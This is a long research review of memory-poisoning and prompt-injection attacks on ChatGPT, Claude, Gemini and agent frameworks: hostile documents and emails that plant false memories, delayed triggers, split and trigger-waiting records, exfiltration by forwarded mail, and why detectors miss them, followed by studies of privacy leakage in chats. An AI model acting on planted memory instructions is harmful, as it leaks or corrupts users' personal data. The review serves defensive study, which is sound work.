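A security flaw lets someone do something the system should forbid. Planting a false memory fits that description, because a stranger writes to a user's account, even if a model does the writing. Within a month of Rehberger's report, the same memory write became half of a working data theft. OpenAI had first told him that a false memory was a model safety issue. Such issues do differ from security flaws, because engineers can usually fix a flaw by correcting the code, while no single patch will stop a model from following strangers' text.

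Anthropic had a similar dispute over a different attack, described in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, in which Claude uploaded a user's data through Anthropic's own API. The company first dismissed the report as a model safety issue, then accepted it as a valid security issue on 30 October 2025, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Turn Claude AI Into Data Thief With New Attack*. When Rehberger reported an attack on Claude's memory in March 2026, the company again closed the ticket as a safety issue. He wrote in Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)* that he sent the work to another address, as the company suggested, and never heard back. He also found Opus 4.7 harder to manipulate than earlier Claude models.

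A company can also argue that an attack is unlikely because the user has to take part, but the user may only have to use the assistant in an ordinary way. Rehberger compared the Gemini attack to phishing because the user has to upload the document and then reply, but both are ordinary things to do with an assistant, and the reply could be a single common word. In Tenable's attack the user only asked a question, and in Radware's email attack the user only asked for help with a mailbox. LayerX's attack required a click on a malicious link, which is closer to the mistakes people have learned to avoid.

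Google's low impact rating is defensible for the attack it was judging, which stored false facts and sent no data out. The same rating would be a poor fit for Radware's altered medical history. Google's low likelihood rating is harder to test, because victims may never find out that a memory was planted.

The last defence is that users can see what the assistant saves. Gemini displayed a notice with a link to the saved information, and ChatGPT displayed "Memory updated". Tenable's screenshots of its successful attack show the ChatGPT notice. The notice appears after the save and helps only users who read it and check the entry. LayerX's forged request wrote to memory without the user's knowledge.

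Checking the list of memories afterwards works better, and both Rehberger and Microsoft recommend it. That advice suited the separate notes that ChatGPT used when Rehberger, Tenable and Radware tested it. It is less suited to the newer profile of the user that ChatGPT builds in the background, because the summary that users see may be incomplete. None of these demonstrations tested whether hostile text can enter that profile, or whether a user would see it there.

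## Controlled experiments on memory

The demonstrations on ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude showed that a planted memory can work, but not how many attempts failed first. In 2026, several research groups measured success rates by running hundreds or thousands of attacks, mostly on assistants they had set up themselves. They also tested how much each defence reduced the assistants' usefulness. Other groups measured how often assistants disclose remembered facts when nobody is attacking them.

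Early laboratory attacks on memory, such as AgentPoison in 2024, assumed that the attacker could write directly to the memory store. Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption as unrealistic in *Trojan Hippo Bench*. In their experiment, and in most others from 2026, the attacker can only send or publish something that the assistant later reads.

### Writing, recall and obedience

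A planted memory does harm only if the assistant saves it, the software brings it into a later conversation and the model acts on it. The overall rate is therefore a product:

P(harm) = P(write) × P(recall, given write) × P(obey, given recall)

The rates at the three stages are multiplied together, so a defence that brings any one of them close to zero also brings the product close to zero. A high rate at one stage therefore means little without the other two.

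Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured the stages separately for six models. To test whether an assistant would save a false memory, they hid an attack in ordinary documents such as news articles, legal filings and code, and tried 700 combinations of a document and a false memory. In 500 of these, the false memory concerned the user's preferences and beliefs or the assistant's manner. In the other 200 it concerned actions, such as always uploading the user's exported files to a certain server. One language model proposed wordings for the attack and another explained why some had failed. They kept wordings that worked across many documents, so an attacker would not need to write a new one for each victim.

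For the later stages, the researchers placed false memories among harmless ones and started a new conversation without the document. Half of the users' requests concerned a subject related to the false memory. The table gives the results for false memories about actions when the request was related. The last column is the product of the other three.

| Model | Saved the false memory | Software recalled it | Model acted on it | Product |
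|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67% | 95% | 89% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% | 4% |

Claude's total is low almost entirely because it saved few of the planted memories. It acted on most of those that reached it. But it saved 64% of the false memories when they concerned preferences and beliefs instead of actions.

Unrelated requests were much safer. GPT-5.5's recall and obedience rates both fell to 13%, and the product fell to about 1.5%. But this test used a separate model to choose which memories to recall. Pulipaka and colleagues say ChatGPT instead loads every saved memory into every conversation. Recall would then be certain, and the product would be 0.915 × 1 × 0.13, or about 12%.

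The product is exact only if researchers measure each stage on cases that passed the one before. Pulipaka and colleagues instead used the same false memories for every model in the later stages, including some a given model would not have saved, because Claude had saved too few to give reliable rates. Their own combined estimates for actions and related requests range from 3% to 66% across the six models, so the 69% in the table is slightly too high.

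They also tried some of their successful attacks on the real websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and the Chinese assistant Kimi in 22 of 25. These attacks had already worked in the test setup, so the figures are evidence that such successes carry over to products, but they don't show how often attacks succeed overall.

### Eager saving and broad recall

In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared two publicly available agent programs, OpenClaw and Hermes. They ran both on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, with default settings and 3,240 test cases, so differences between the two come from the software around the model.

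Hermes saved the planted content in 67% of cases on average and OpenClaw in 34%. In a later session, the saved content influenced Hermes's answers 65% of the time and OpenClaw's 17%. This second rate combines recalling the content and obeying it. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and then averaging gives an overall success rate of about 43% against Hermes and 5% against OpenClaw.

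Hermes instructs its model to save information more freely. It also condenses material into memory at a limit of 2,200 characters, which an attacker's text can easily reach. Hermes adds its saved memory to the model's standing instructions at the start of each session, whereas OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model requests it. These features are useful for an agent that works on long projects, but Dash and colleagues concluded that they also make Hermes easier to poison.

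The gap was widest for false facts that contained no instruction, such as a network guide's claim that re-entering a password at a certain help-desk address was standard procedure for staying on the Wi-Fi. OpenClaw saved such facts in 8% of cases and Hermes in 65%. But OpenClaw saved the content in 68% of cases that used the delayed trick Rehberger had used on Gemini, in which the assistant saves the content only after the user gives a common reply.

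An agent with no policy on what to save is even easier to attack. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) built office assistants from five existing memory systems and ran each with four models. The assistants automatically read incoming emails and calendar invitations. In one attack, the attacker sent an email saying that a colleague's address had changed. When the user later asked the assistant to write to that colleague, it sent the message to the attacker.

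Across 16 such scenarios, each repeated five times, the assistants saved the false information about 98% of the time. Assistants running GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash recalled it in roughly 94% of tests. On average across all models, the false information changed the assistant's behaviour in about 60% of tests. The 98% save rate reflects the lack of a filter more than the cleverness of the attack, since most of these systems store whatever arrives. The two exceptions rewrite messages before saving them, and sometimes lost the attacker's content in the process.

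One of those two, ExpeL, stores past attempts at tasks as examples instead of storing facts. It acted on planted memories 28% to 63% of the time, depending on the model, which was less often than the other systems. But it followed ordinary prompt injections 92% of the time, while most of the others almost never did.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich (2026) also found that how a system stores information matters. They ran 155 multi-session tasks on five memory systems. All five were vulnerable to poisoning, but its later effects varied substantially.

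### Stealing from a simulated mailbox

Das and colleagues tested whether a single hostile email could make an AI assistant leak what a user said after weeks of further conversation. Their simulated assistant could read and send email. The attacker's email planted a memory telling the assistant to forward anything the user wrote about money, health, legal matters, tax or identity. After a series of harmless sessions, the user mentioned one of these subjects. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the assistant emailed the attacker all the personal information in the user's message.

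The experiment assumed a strong attacker. An automated search rewrote the email for up to 40 rounds, using details of the assistant's instructions, tools and memory design. The researchers then tested the best version on messages not used in the search. They argued that a real attacker could do the same by building a copy of a public product. Each published rate is based on 60 runs.

With no defence and 100 harmless sessions in between, the attack succeeded in 80% to 100% of runs on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15% to 85% on GPT-5-mini, depending on the memory design. The 15% rate came from a design in which the model keeps an explicit list of notes, much like ChatGPT's saved memories, but the same design gave 85% with Gemini. Emails written for GPT-5-mini also worked unchanged on the larger GPT-5 in up to 70% of runs.

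These rates varied when the researchers shuffled the harmless sessions in 20 further trials. On the design that keeps the whole conversation history, 14 trials reached 100% and the others were substantially lower.

Das and colleagues then tested four defences and measured how well the assistant still performed seven kinds of ordinary tasks. The table shows their results for Gemini with a memory that cuts past conversations into pieces and searches them.

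| Defence | Attack success | Average success on ordinary tasks | What suffers most |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% | – |
| Save only what the user typed | 5% | 89% | Recalling the assistant's own earlier suggestions |
| Save nothing from a session that read the inbox | 5% | 71% | Recalling anything learned in such a session |
| Limit each stored piece to 80 characters | 30% | 89% | No single kind of task |
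| Block sending after contact with outside material | 0% | 71% | Replying to an email the assistant has read |

The last defence comes with a proof. Once the assistant reads the inbox, the software labels the session as tainted, along with every memory written afterwards in that session. A later session that recalls a tainted memory becomes tainted too, and the software then blocks it from sending anything. The planted instruction has to be recalled before it can take effect, and recalling it blocks the theft.

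The proof holds only if the labels follow the data everywhere, so it fails if the agent copies tainted material into a memory without the label. The defence also blocks only outgoing messages, so it would not have protected the user whose medical history Radware altered in ChatGPT's memory.

The averages in the table understate how much usefulness some people would lose. The block on sending email would hardly affect a user who never sends email through the assistant, but it would remove the main reason for having an assistant for someone who relies on it to answer email.

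### Why detectors and filters miss some planted memories

Software that detects prompt injection mostly looks for commands hidden in outside text, but a poisoned memory may contain none. Dash and colleagues tested four such detectors. The best, PromptArmor, caught 84% of attacks with an explicit instruction or trigger but only 43% of those that resembled ordinary information, and adapting it to memory attacks did not help. Another, CommandSans, wrongly flagged 45% of harmless examples.

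Torres and colleagues found an even larger gap. When they had a ChatGPT model look for injections using PromptArmor's method, it caught 85% of emails written as orders and 6% of those that made polite requests or stated false facts. A second detector, DataFilter, caught none of the emails.

Another weakness is that many defences examine outside material only when it arrives. Once the assistant has saved the attacker's text, the software may present it in later conversations as part of the standing instructions, which models learn to trust more than a web page. A detector that checks only web pages and emails will not examine the text again.

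A provider can also instruct the model not to save memories from outside documents. Pulipaka and colleagues found that with a simple warning of this kind, GPT-5.4 still saved 97% of false memories about preferences and beliefs. A more carefully optimised warning cut this to zero, and the models still saved things when users asked them to. But when the attacker could adapt to the optimised warning, the success rate rose from 6% to 65% against Kimi K2.6, while it stayed at zero against Claude and Gemini.

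A filter can instead examine each memory just before the software saves it. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on ten models and three types of memory, using 1,227 hand-checked cases. Some of the attacks arrived in the user's own messages, which assumes the attacker has more access than someone who can only send an email. The paper divided the attacks into three groups.

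- A single record is harmful by itself, such as a false address for a company's server.
- Several records are harmless separately and harmful together. One might mention that there are two servers, another that the new one is faster, and a third might give the attacker's address for it.
- A record does nothing until a certain situation arises, such as an instruction to copy a stranger into the monthly financial report.

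The researchers counted how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

| Kind of attack | No defence | Consistency check before saving | Three defences combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| One harmful record | 45% | 5% | 4% |
| Harm split over several records | 52% | 23% | 12% |
| Record that waits for a trigger | 77% | 28% | 14% |
| Ordinary tasks answered correctly | 94% | 94% | 94% |

A filter that examines one record at a time cannot detect harm that arises only when records are combined. An attack split across several records can exploit this, but it works only if the software recalls all the pieces together. If each of three pieces had an independent 80% chance of recall (an illustrative figure), all three would be recalled only 51% of the time. In the experiment, 39% of the split attacks got past the filter but failed because the software did not recall every piece.

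For records that wait for a trigger, the blind spot seems less fundamental than Gao and colleagues suggest. An instruction to copy a stranger into financial reports looks suspicious before anyone writes a report, and the check prevented most of these attacks. A stricter filter could catch more of them by checking where a record came from and whether it contains instructions.

Torres and colleagues built such a filter. In their strictest version, one model scored each candidate memory on a seven-point checklist that included its source and potential for harm, and a second model looked for signs that the attacker had manipulated the first. With three of the four models, the filter let in an average of 15% of the attacks. With the small Llama 3.1 8B, which handled the checklist badly, it let in 77%.

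Adding a second check at recall brought overall attack success below 12% for the three stronger models and to 20% for Llama. Answer-quality scores fell by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the memory system the researchers examined most closely. However, their attackers did not know about the defence and could not adapt to it. The Kimi result suggests that a determined attacker might do considerably better.

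### How far the test systems resemble ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

The experiment by Pulipaka and colleagues comes closest to consumer products. They imitated the providers' own instructions and memory tools and checked some results on live websites. They found that GPT-5.5 saved nearly everything in a ChatGPT-style setup and much less in setups modelled on Claude's and Gemini's. A provider can therefore change how much its assistant saves without changing the model, so an old measurement may no longer describe the product.

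Dash and colleagues tested two working programs, OpenClaw and Hermes, but with only one model. In the email, Slack and web cases, they gave the agent the hostile text directly, labelled as untrusted, instead of having the agent fetch it. The label may have made the attacks harder. Das and colleagues used simulated office assistants, as did Torres and colleagues. Gao and colleagues used three general types of memory to represent many systems.

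These substitutes usually lack the monitoring and safety checks of a commercial service, so their rates may be higher than a commercial product's, or lower if the product has more connected accounts. The experiments focused on saved notes and searchable stores, not the background profile that ChatGPT now also uses. The rates are more useful for comparing designs within one experiment than for estimating a ChatGPT user's chance of an attack.

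### Remembered facts in the wrong setting

Memory can expose private facts without an attacker. For example, a user might tell an assistant about their high blood pressure while preparing for a doctor's appointment, then months later ask it to write to a financial adviser. If the message mentions the blood pressure, most people would consider it a breach of privacy, even though the user supplied the information.

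The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) explains such cases by arguing that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. A patient can properly share a diagnosis with a doctor, but the patient's assistant should not pass it to a financial adviser. Whether a disclosure is acceptable therefore depends on who receives the fact and for what purpose, so it is not enough to sort facts into secret and public.

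*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tests this with ten invented people, who have an average of 147 remembered facts and about 45 writing tasks each, such as a message to a landlord or an application for a bank loan. GPT-5 judged whether each fact was necessary or inappropriate for each task from the viewpoints of people with strong, moderate and weak concern for privacy. The researchers kept only the judgements that were the same from all three viewpoints.

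Each model then received all the memories and wrote every message five times. The researchers measured the violation rate, which is the share of a person's facts that the model disclosed at least once where they didn't belong, and completeness, which is the share of necessary facts that it included. Both scores are needed because a model that disclosed nothing would have no violations but would be useless.

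GPT-4o had the lowest violation rate, 15%, but included only 44% of the necessary facts. GPT-5 had a violation rate of 25% and included 57% of the necessary facts. The corresponding figures were 44% and 59% for Claude Sonnet 4, and 69% and 58% for the open-weight Qwen-3 32B. Models could usually tell which subject was relevant but not which details within it. Telling them to protect privacy made them share almost everything or almost nothing.

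GPT-5 had inappropriately disclosed 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40 tasks. The figure rose to 25% when the model wrote each message five times. These percentages are cumulative shares of facts disclosed, not shares of messages that leaked something. They grow because a fact needs to be disclosed only once to count. If a fact has a probability p of appearing in any one message, the probability that it appears in at least one of n messages is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With an illustrative p of 1%, that is 33% after 40 messages.

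GPT-5 supplied the judgements for *CIMemories* and was also one of the models tested, so it may have had an advantage. The test also measures agreement with one model's judgements about social norms. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) uses a different benchmark in its main experiments because many of the memories in *CIMemories* make sense only alongside others, and because the released data lacks a large part of the labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

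Later studies found the same problem. *BenchPreS* tested whether models leave out a user's remembered preferences when writing to third parties, and the models that followed preferences most closely also applied them more often where they didn't belong. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes a model that, after additional training to be helpful, could add unrequested details of an inheritance dispute to a visa application. These results suggest that some of the training that makes assistants more responsive to users also makes them more likely to share personal information inappropriately.

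Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, tested actual products in June and July 2026. They created accounts on the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, and chatted as two invented people, each with about 83 personal facts. Only Gemini would send an email by itself. Using prompts meant to draw out remembered facts, the researchers got it to put 59 of the 83 into messages to an outside recipient at least once, including a miscarriage and an immigration status. Identifiers such as passport numbers leaked much less, but the messages did reveal a full legal name and a home address. Because the prompts were deliberately chosen, the rate in ordinary use could be far lower.

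The researchers also checked how much of the stored information users could see. They deleted the chat history, kept the memory and asked about each fact. ChatGPT had retained 67 of the 83 facts, but its list of memories showed only 33. Claude had retained 26 and listed 21. Gemini and Copilot had also retained facts but displayed none of them.

Pasted text could add to an assistant's memory by accident. When the researchers pasted in documents or emails containing words such as "remember" and then asked for help with them, the share of facts that Copilot stored rose from 40% to 65%, and Claude's share rose from 31% to 47%. In July, Anthropic changed how Claude's memory works, so the Claude figures may not apply to its current design.

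Finally, Jarin and colleagues deleted both the chats and the memories, waited 48 hours and asked again. ChatGPT still gave the correct fact in 27% of answers to direct questions after ordinary conversations, compared with 0.6% for Claude and 0% for Gemini. Lucky guesses could explain a rate as low as Claude's, since some facts, such as a person's diet, are easy to guess. They are a poor explanation for ChatGPT's answers, which included a diagnosis of ulcerative colitis and the approval of a work visa. OpenAI allows itself 30 days to erase deleted chats, so the test does not prove that it broke that promise, but ChatGPT could still use deleted facts during that period.

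## What people tell assistants and what they think happens to it

The experiments on memory used invented people with invented secrets. Real conversations are harder to study because providers don't publish them. Researchers have instead collected chats from share links, paid people to donate their chat histories, and analysed conversations from a free chatbot whose users agreed to publication. Each method captures different people and chats, which affects the results.

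### Chats that people had shared

In *Chatbot Confessions*, Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues (2026) analysed 100,342 conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. They collected the links from search engines and web archives in August 2025 and used a language model to search only the users' messages for 44 types of private data. The model flagged 8,131 conversations, or 8.1%.

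Location details, mostly addresses, were the largest group, with 3,485 findings, followed by names, jobs, family details and similar descriptions, with 2,217. The model found financial data 447 times, health data 327 times and login secrets, such as passwords and access keys, 250 times, or about once in every 400 conversations. It rated 76% of findings as low risk, typically because they contained a single detail that would not identify anyone by itself. It rated 247 as critical, a level meant for cases such as exposed passwords or the health records of an identifiable person.

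Three privacy experts read 200 of the conversations to check the model. It missed 31 of the 100 they thought contained private data and wrongly flagged 14 of the other 100. It also missed many jobs and employers. It reported location details about twice as often as the experts did, partly because it counted general mentions of a city. The count for location, the largest category, is therefore probably too high.

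However, these error rates can't be used to correct the 8.1% figure. If the model had wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless chats in the whole collection, those alone would have numbered about 13,000, more than it flagged in total. The 200 test conversations must have been harder to judge than the rest.

The rate also varied by service, from 7% for ChatGPT and 10% for Gemini to 37% for Copilot, which supplied only 2,571 of the conversations. People may use Copilot more for work documents, or its links may have reached the archives by a different route. The overall figure mainly reflects ChatGPT, which supplied 87% of the sample.

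Long conversations contained more private data. The model flagged private data in 20% of the 2,036 longest, and 60% of the findings came in the last quarter of the user's messages. Mollaeefar and colleagues suggest that people may become less careful as a chat goes on, but note that some tasks need the sensitive details late. Their method may also inflate the 60%. They divided each message's position by the number of messages, so a chat that consists of one long pasted document would probably count as entirely "late".

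The Washington Post studied 47,000 shared ChatGPT conversations from June 2024 to August 2025 and found that people overwhelmingly wanted advice and companionship, not help with productivity, according to Slashdot. The newspaper downloaded 93,268 conversations from the Internet Archive, kept the recent ones that were mainly in English, and had people classify a random sample of 500 by topic, according to aritang, in *ChatGPT usage*. The stated margin of error of about four percentage points covers only random sampling error within the collection, not differences between the chats people share and those they keep private.

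OpenAI's own study of ChatGPT use avoids that problem. It drew on more than a million conversations from users worldwide, according to the United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. But software removed personal information before classifying the messages, so the study can't show how much people disclosed.

Smaller analyses can give a misleading impression of how often users share private information. SafetyDetectives, a site that reviews security products, examined 1,000 of the ChatGPT chats that became public in August 2025 and found full names, addresses, phone numbers and CVs, according to CISO2CISO's *Leaked ChatGPT Chats*. Breaker Rolfe (2025), in *Users Share Personal, Emotional, Confidential Info with ChatGPT*, took this to mean that users routinely share such things. But the chats averaged more than 43,000 words each. Even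 allowing for the assistant's replies, these were very long conversations, the kind in which Mollaeefar and colleagues found the most private data.

There seems to be no comparable rate for Grok or Claude. Yan and colleagues' dataset includes chats from both, but they removed names and contact details before publishing it, so nobody can use it to count those details. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reports that an August 2026 version of the dataset held 13,149 Grok chats and 911 Claude chats.

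For Claude, the only evidence is examples that reporters picked out in July 2026. Nolan mentioned cryptocurrency wallet keys. Tech2's *Claude's private chats turned up on Google* listed what the news site Futurism had found, including an apparently real medical report, clinical trial data with patients' names, and lists of primary school children with phone numbers. These examples show how serious an exposure can be but not how common such chats are.

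Many of the disclosures people make to assistants concern someone other than the user. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), a study of ChatGPT conversations that people had published through a browser extension, found that users often shared other people's information when they wanted help with a task involving friends, colleagues or clients. One user pasted in an email exchange about complaints over their living conditions and asked what to do next.

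Mollaeefar and colleagues regard their 8.1% as a minimum, because people presumably share the chats they consider harmless. That is plausible, but people also share chats because the chats are funny or outrageous, as *sharetrawl*'s maker pointed out. Donated chat histories provide a partial check because they also include conversations the donor never meant to show anyone.

### Chats that people donated

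*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024), the best-known early study, used conversations from a free chatbot that ran on OpenAI's models. Personally identifiable information appeared in 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit code, where the researchers had not expected it. A person who wants a letter translated usually pastes in the whole letter, including names. Software that looks for identifiers missed sensitive subjects such as drug habits and detailed sexual preferences. Mollaeefar and colleagues point out that anonymous access to the chatbot attracted an unusual group of users and a disproportionate amount of offensive content.

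In February 2026, researchers at Rutgers University paid people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to export everything they had ever typed into ChatGPT. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) used a language model to examine all 1,242,109 messages and found personal information in 34.5% of them. The table shows some of the 20 categories, with message counts calculated from the published percentages.

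| Category | Share of flagged messages | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Job and education | 25.1% | 107,800 |
| Lifestyle and habits | 18.7% | 80,200 |
| Mental state, personality, mood | 11.6% | 49,700 |
| Location and movements | 11.0% | 47,000 |
| Wealth and salary | 5.9% | 25,200 |
| Physical health | 3.9% | 16,600 |
| Personal identifiers | 2.0% | 8,600 |
| Account credentials | 1.9% | 8,000 |
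| Mental health | 1.4% | 6,100 |
| Criminal records | 0.4% | 1,600 |

The total probably overcounts what most people would call private. The researchers told the model to flag direct statements about age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, but most of the flagged messages concerned work, habits or mood, so it seems to have applied the instruction very loosely. When the researchers read a sample themselves, they noted that a riddle told in the first person is not a disclosure.

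The definition makes a large difference even with the same donors. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) found health information in about 21% of the 179,057 donated conversations they examined. Zaman and Garimella's physical and mental health categories contain about 22,700 messages. Even if each message came from a different conversation, they would cover only about 11% of the roughly 200,000 donated conversations.

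Much of the gap comes from what counted as health information. The largest group in Zaman and Hoque's 21% were people who gave their age, gender or occupation in a health or fitness question, followed by those who mentioned diet, exercise or sleep. Only about 8% of the health conversations revealed a stigmatised condition, such as addiction or a sexually transmitted infection, and about 9% named a hospital or doctor. The model rated 3.6% of all conversations as a high or extreme privacy risk, or about 6,500 conversations from 1,057 people, an average of six each.

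Donors are not typical users either. They were willing to give researchers their whole chat history for money, they could have deleted embarrassing chats first, and about 77% were under 35. Software also replaced names and places with neutral labels before the analysis, so the study undercounts identifying details. All of these factors except the donors' youth probably make the rates too low.

Removing personal details from donated chats gives donors only limited protection. Zaman and Garimella removed every message in which users directly described themselves, then asked a language model to infer the users' traits from the rest. It scored 0.86 for country and 0.76 for gender, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong guesses and missed cases. The first 5% of a person's messages was often enough. But the model misidentified about half of the women as men, often because they asked technical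 questions, and it never correctly identified anyone as 45 or over. Someone reading an "anonymised" chat history could therefore learn some users' personal details and be confidently wrong about others'.

### What ChatGPT chose to remember

Donated histories also contain the memories that ChatGPT saved about users. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had used their legal right to get a copy of their data and then donated it. ChatGPT had saved 2,050 memories about 65 of them. The researchers searched the message before each memory for words such as "remember" or "store" and found a request in only 4% of cases. ChatGPT had saved the other 96% without being asked.

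Zaman and Hoque got almost the same result, 95%, for 7,051 memories from 766 of their donors. They searched in several languages and allowed for typing errors. Both searches would miss requests phrased without the usual words, but only a great many such requests would change the results much. OpenAI's documentation did say that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked.

OpenAI's stated aim of keeping sensitive details out of memory unless the user asks is hard to reconcile with the data. In the first study, GPT-4o judged that 28% of the memories contained personal data and 7% contained data that European law gives special protection, most often about health. About 35% of the users had some health information in their memories. The 7% is roughly 140 memories, but users had requested only 84 memories of any kind. If the classification is right, ChatGPT must have saved dozens of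 sensitive memories without being asked. The exact number is uncertain because GPT-4o agreed with the human annotators only 74% of the time.

Zaman and Hoque's figures on health in memories conflict. Their model classified 41% of memories as health disclosures but rated 82% of memories as having no privacy risk. Most of the 41% were details such as age or occupation. About 7% of memories contained symptoms, stigmatised conditions, clinical identifiers, or names of doctors and clinics, which is a better estimate than 41% and closer to what the other team found.

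The memories were mostly accurate. GPT-4o classified 77% as repeating or paraphrasing something the user had said, and 4% as having no support in the conversation, in some cases because they came from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not access. Other memories went beyond what the user had said. For example, when one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana. Similarly, Zaman and Hoque describe a memory that recorded a "persistent dry cough" after what they took to be a question about a temporary illness.

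Both teams studied the older saved notes, and nobody has yet published a similar analysis of ChatGPT's background profile.

### What users believe

For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), Grosse and Ebert screened a representative sample of 3,270 UK adults and, in June and July 2024, surveyed 906 of them who used an assistant at least weekly. Of these users, 54% did not know whether providers could use their data to improve the model, 36% knew that they could and 10% believed that it did not happen. Most (76%) were not sure whether they could opt out, and 14% knew that they could.

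Most respondents said they were careful. More than 92% said they had never entered a password, bank account number or passport number at work. In leisure use, 37% said they entered nothing sensitive, while 26% said they never removed sensitive details. But Grosse and Ebert acknowledge that people may not think of a sentence like "I'm suffering from depression, what can I do?" as sensitive.

The wording of the question seems to matter. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) asked 300 American ChatGPT users about particular subjects instead. About 47% had discussed their health, 35% their finances and 13% legal matters, and 82% considered chat data sensitive or highly sensitive. The two surveys took place in different countries and years, so wording may not explain the whole difference.

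University researchers did much of this work, but the main commercial survey comes from DuckDuckGo, a search company that promotes itself on privacy and gains if people worry about other companies' assistants. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Know Your Secrets* (2026) reports that one in three AI users in the poll had told a chatbot something they had kept from people they trusted, and that 53% did not know, or were unsure, whether AI tools train on chats. The article gives no sample size. The 53% is close to Grosse and Ebert's figure from two years earlier, but it combines people who answered "no" with people who weren't sure.

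People's ideas about memory vary even more. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) reports that, in interviews about ChatGPT, some users thought memory lasted only for the current conversation, others thought it was part of the model's training data, and some said they did not understand it. Users who think memory ends with the conversation have no reason to look for old entries in the settings.

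Some users trust deletion too much and others too little. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) interviewed women who had asked assistants about sexual and reproductive health. All of them said privacy was a strong reason to delete their data, but some assumed typing "Delete" into the chat would delete it. Users whose posts appear in *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025) suspected that ChatGPT only hid deleted conversations. That contradicts OpenAI's policy, but ChatGPT's answers in Jarin and colleagues' deletion test make the suspicion understandable. People interviewed for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026) wanted proof that companies had deleted chats as promised.

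Much less is known about what people think a share link does. The closest evidence is *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a Duke University survey experiment with 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support at least monthly. Each person read descriptions of four out of nine privacy controls and rated how each would change their willingness to use a chatbot, compared with not having that control, on a scale from "strongly decrease" to "strongly increase".

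People rated the ability to delete conversations highest. Compared with deletion, the odds of a higher rating were 58% lower for a control over whether chats were private or publicly shareable, and 69% lower for an opt-out from training. In their written answers, 35 people worried about exposing themselves by accident, for instance by choosing the wrong setting. Kwesi and colleagues conclude that merely having a sharing option makes people feel less protected. The odds don't show this, because they compare sharing controls with deletion, not with a chatbot that has no sharing option. The written answers support it better, though they come from a tenth of the sample.

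### Whether exposure was the user's choice

When Claude's shared chats appeared in Google search results, Anthropic replied that users had chosen to make them public. The users had pressed a button, but whether they chose to publish their chats depends on what they thought the button did and on how often people accept a product's defaults.

Few people change the less visible settings. Of the people Kwesi and colleagues asked about each control, 46% had deleted an emotionally sensitive conversation, but only 14% had opted out of training. In the donated histories, Zaman and Hoque found saved memories for 766 of 1,057 donors, so at most 28% kept memory off throughout. Among the 80 European and American donors, the limit is 19%. The true shares are probably lower, because ChatGPT may have had nothing to save for some people who left memory on.

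People may leave a default alone because they are happy with it or because they don't know enough to change it, and the rates don't show which. The British survey suggests ignorance, at least about training, because three-quarters of users weren't sure they could opt out. *Beyond PII* (2025) cites another survey, by Malki and colleagues, that found little use of privacy controls and mistaken expectations about what opting out and deleting would do.

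Providers could directly test the effect of a clearer warning by showing randomly chosen users different versions of a share screen and counting how many share the chat. This would be easy, since they already test other product changes this way. No published experiment seems to have done it, so nobody knows how many of the exposed chats a clearer warning would have prevented.

The closest experiments changed other parts of the interface. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) added a privacy panel to a chatbot, and the ten students who used it reported more caution afterwards, but people who know they are in a privacy study may well say this anyway. There is better evidence that design can make people less careful. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) tested chatbots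 designed to draw out personal details. The most effective ones offered something personal in return, and their users noticed little risk.

Providers can reply that some products did warn people, as with ChatGPT's tick box, Meta AI's disclaimer and Claude's notice for published artifacts. 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* reports that OpenAI did not dispute the higher count of about 100,000 exposed conversations. That is about one for every 8,000 of the more than 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had by October 2025, which gives some support to the idea that most people who saw the box understood it.

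But most of those 800 million people probably never opened the share screen. The relevant figure is the proportion of people who ticked the box by mistake after seeing it. Only OpenAI could estimate that, and it chose to withdraw the feature. The reply also doesn't apply to people who shared Grok or Claude chats, since they saw no such warning.

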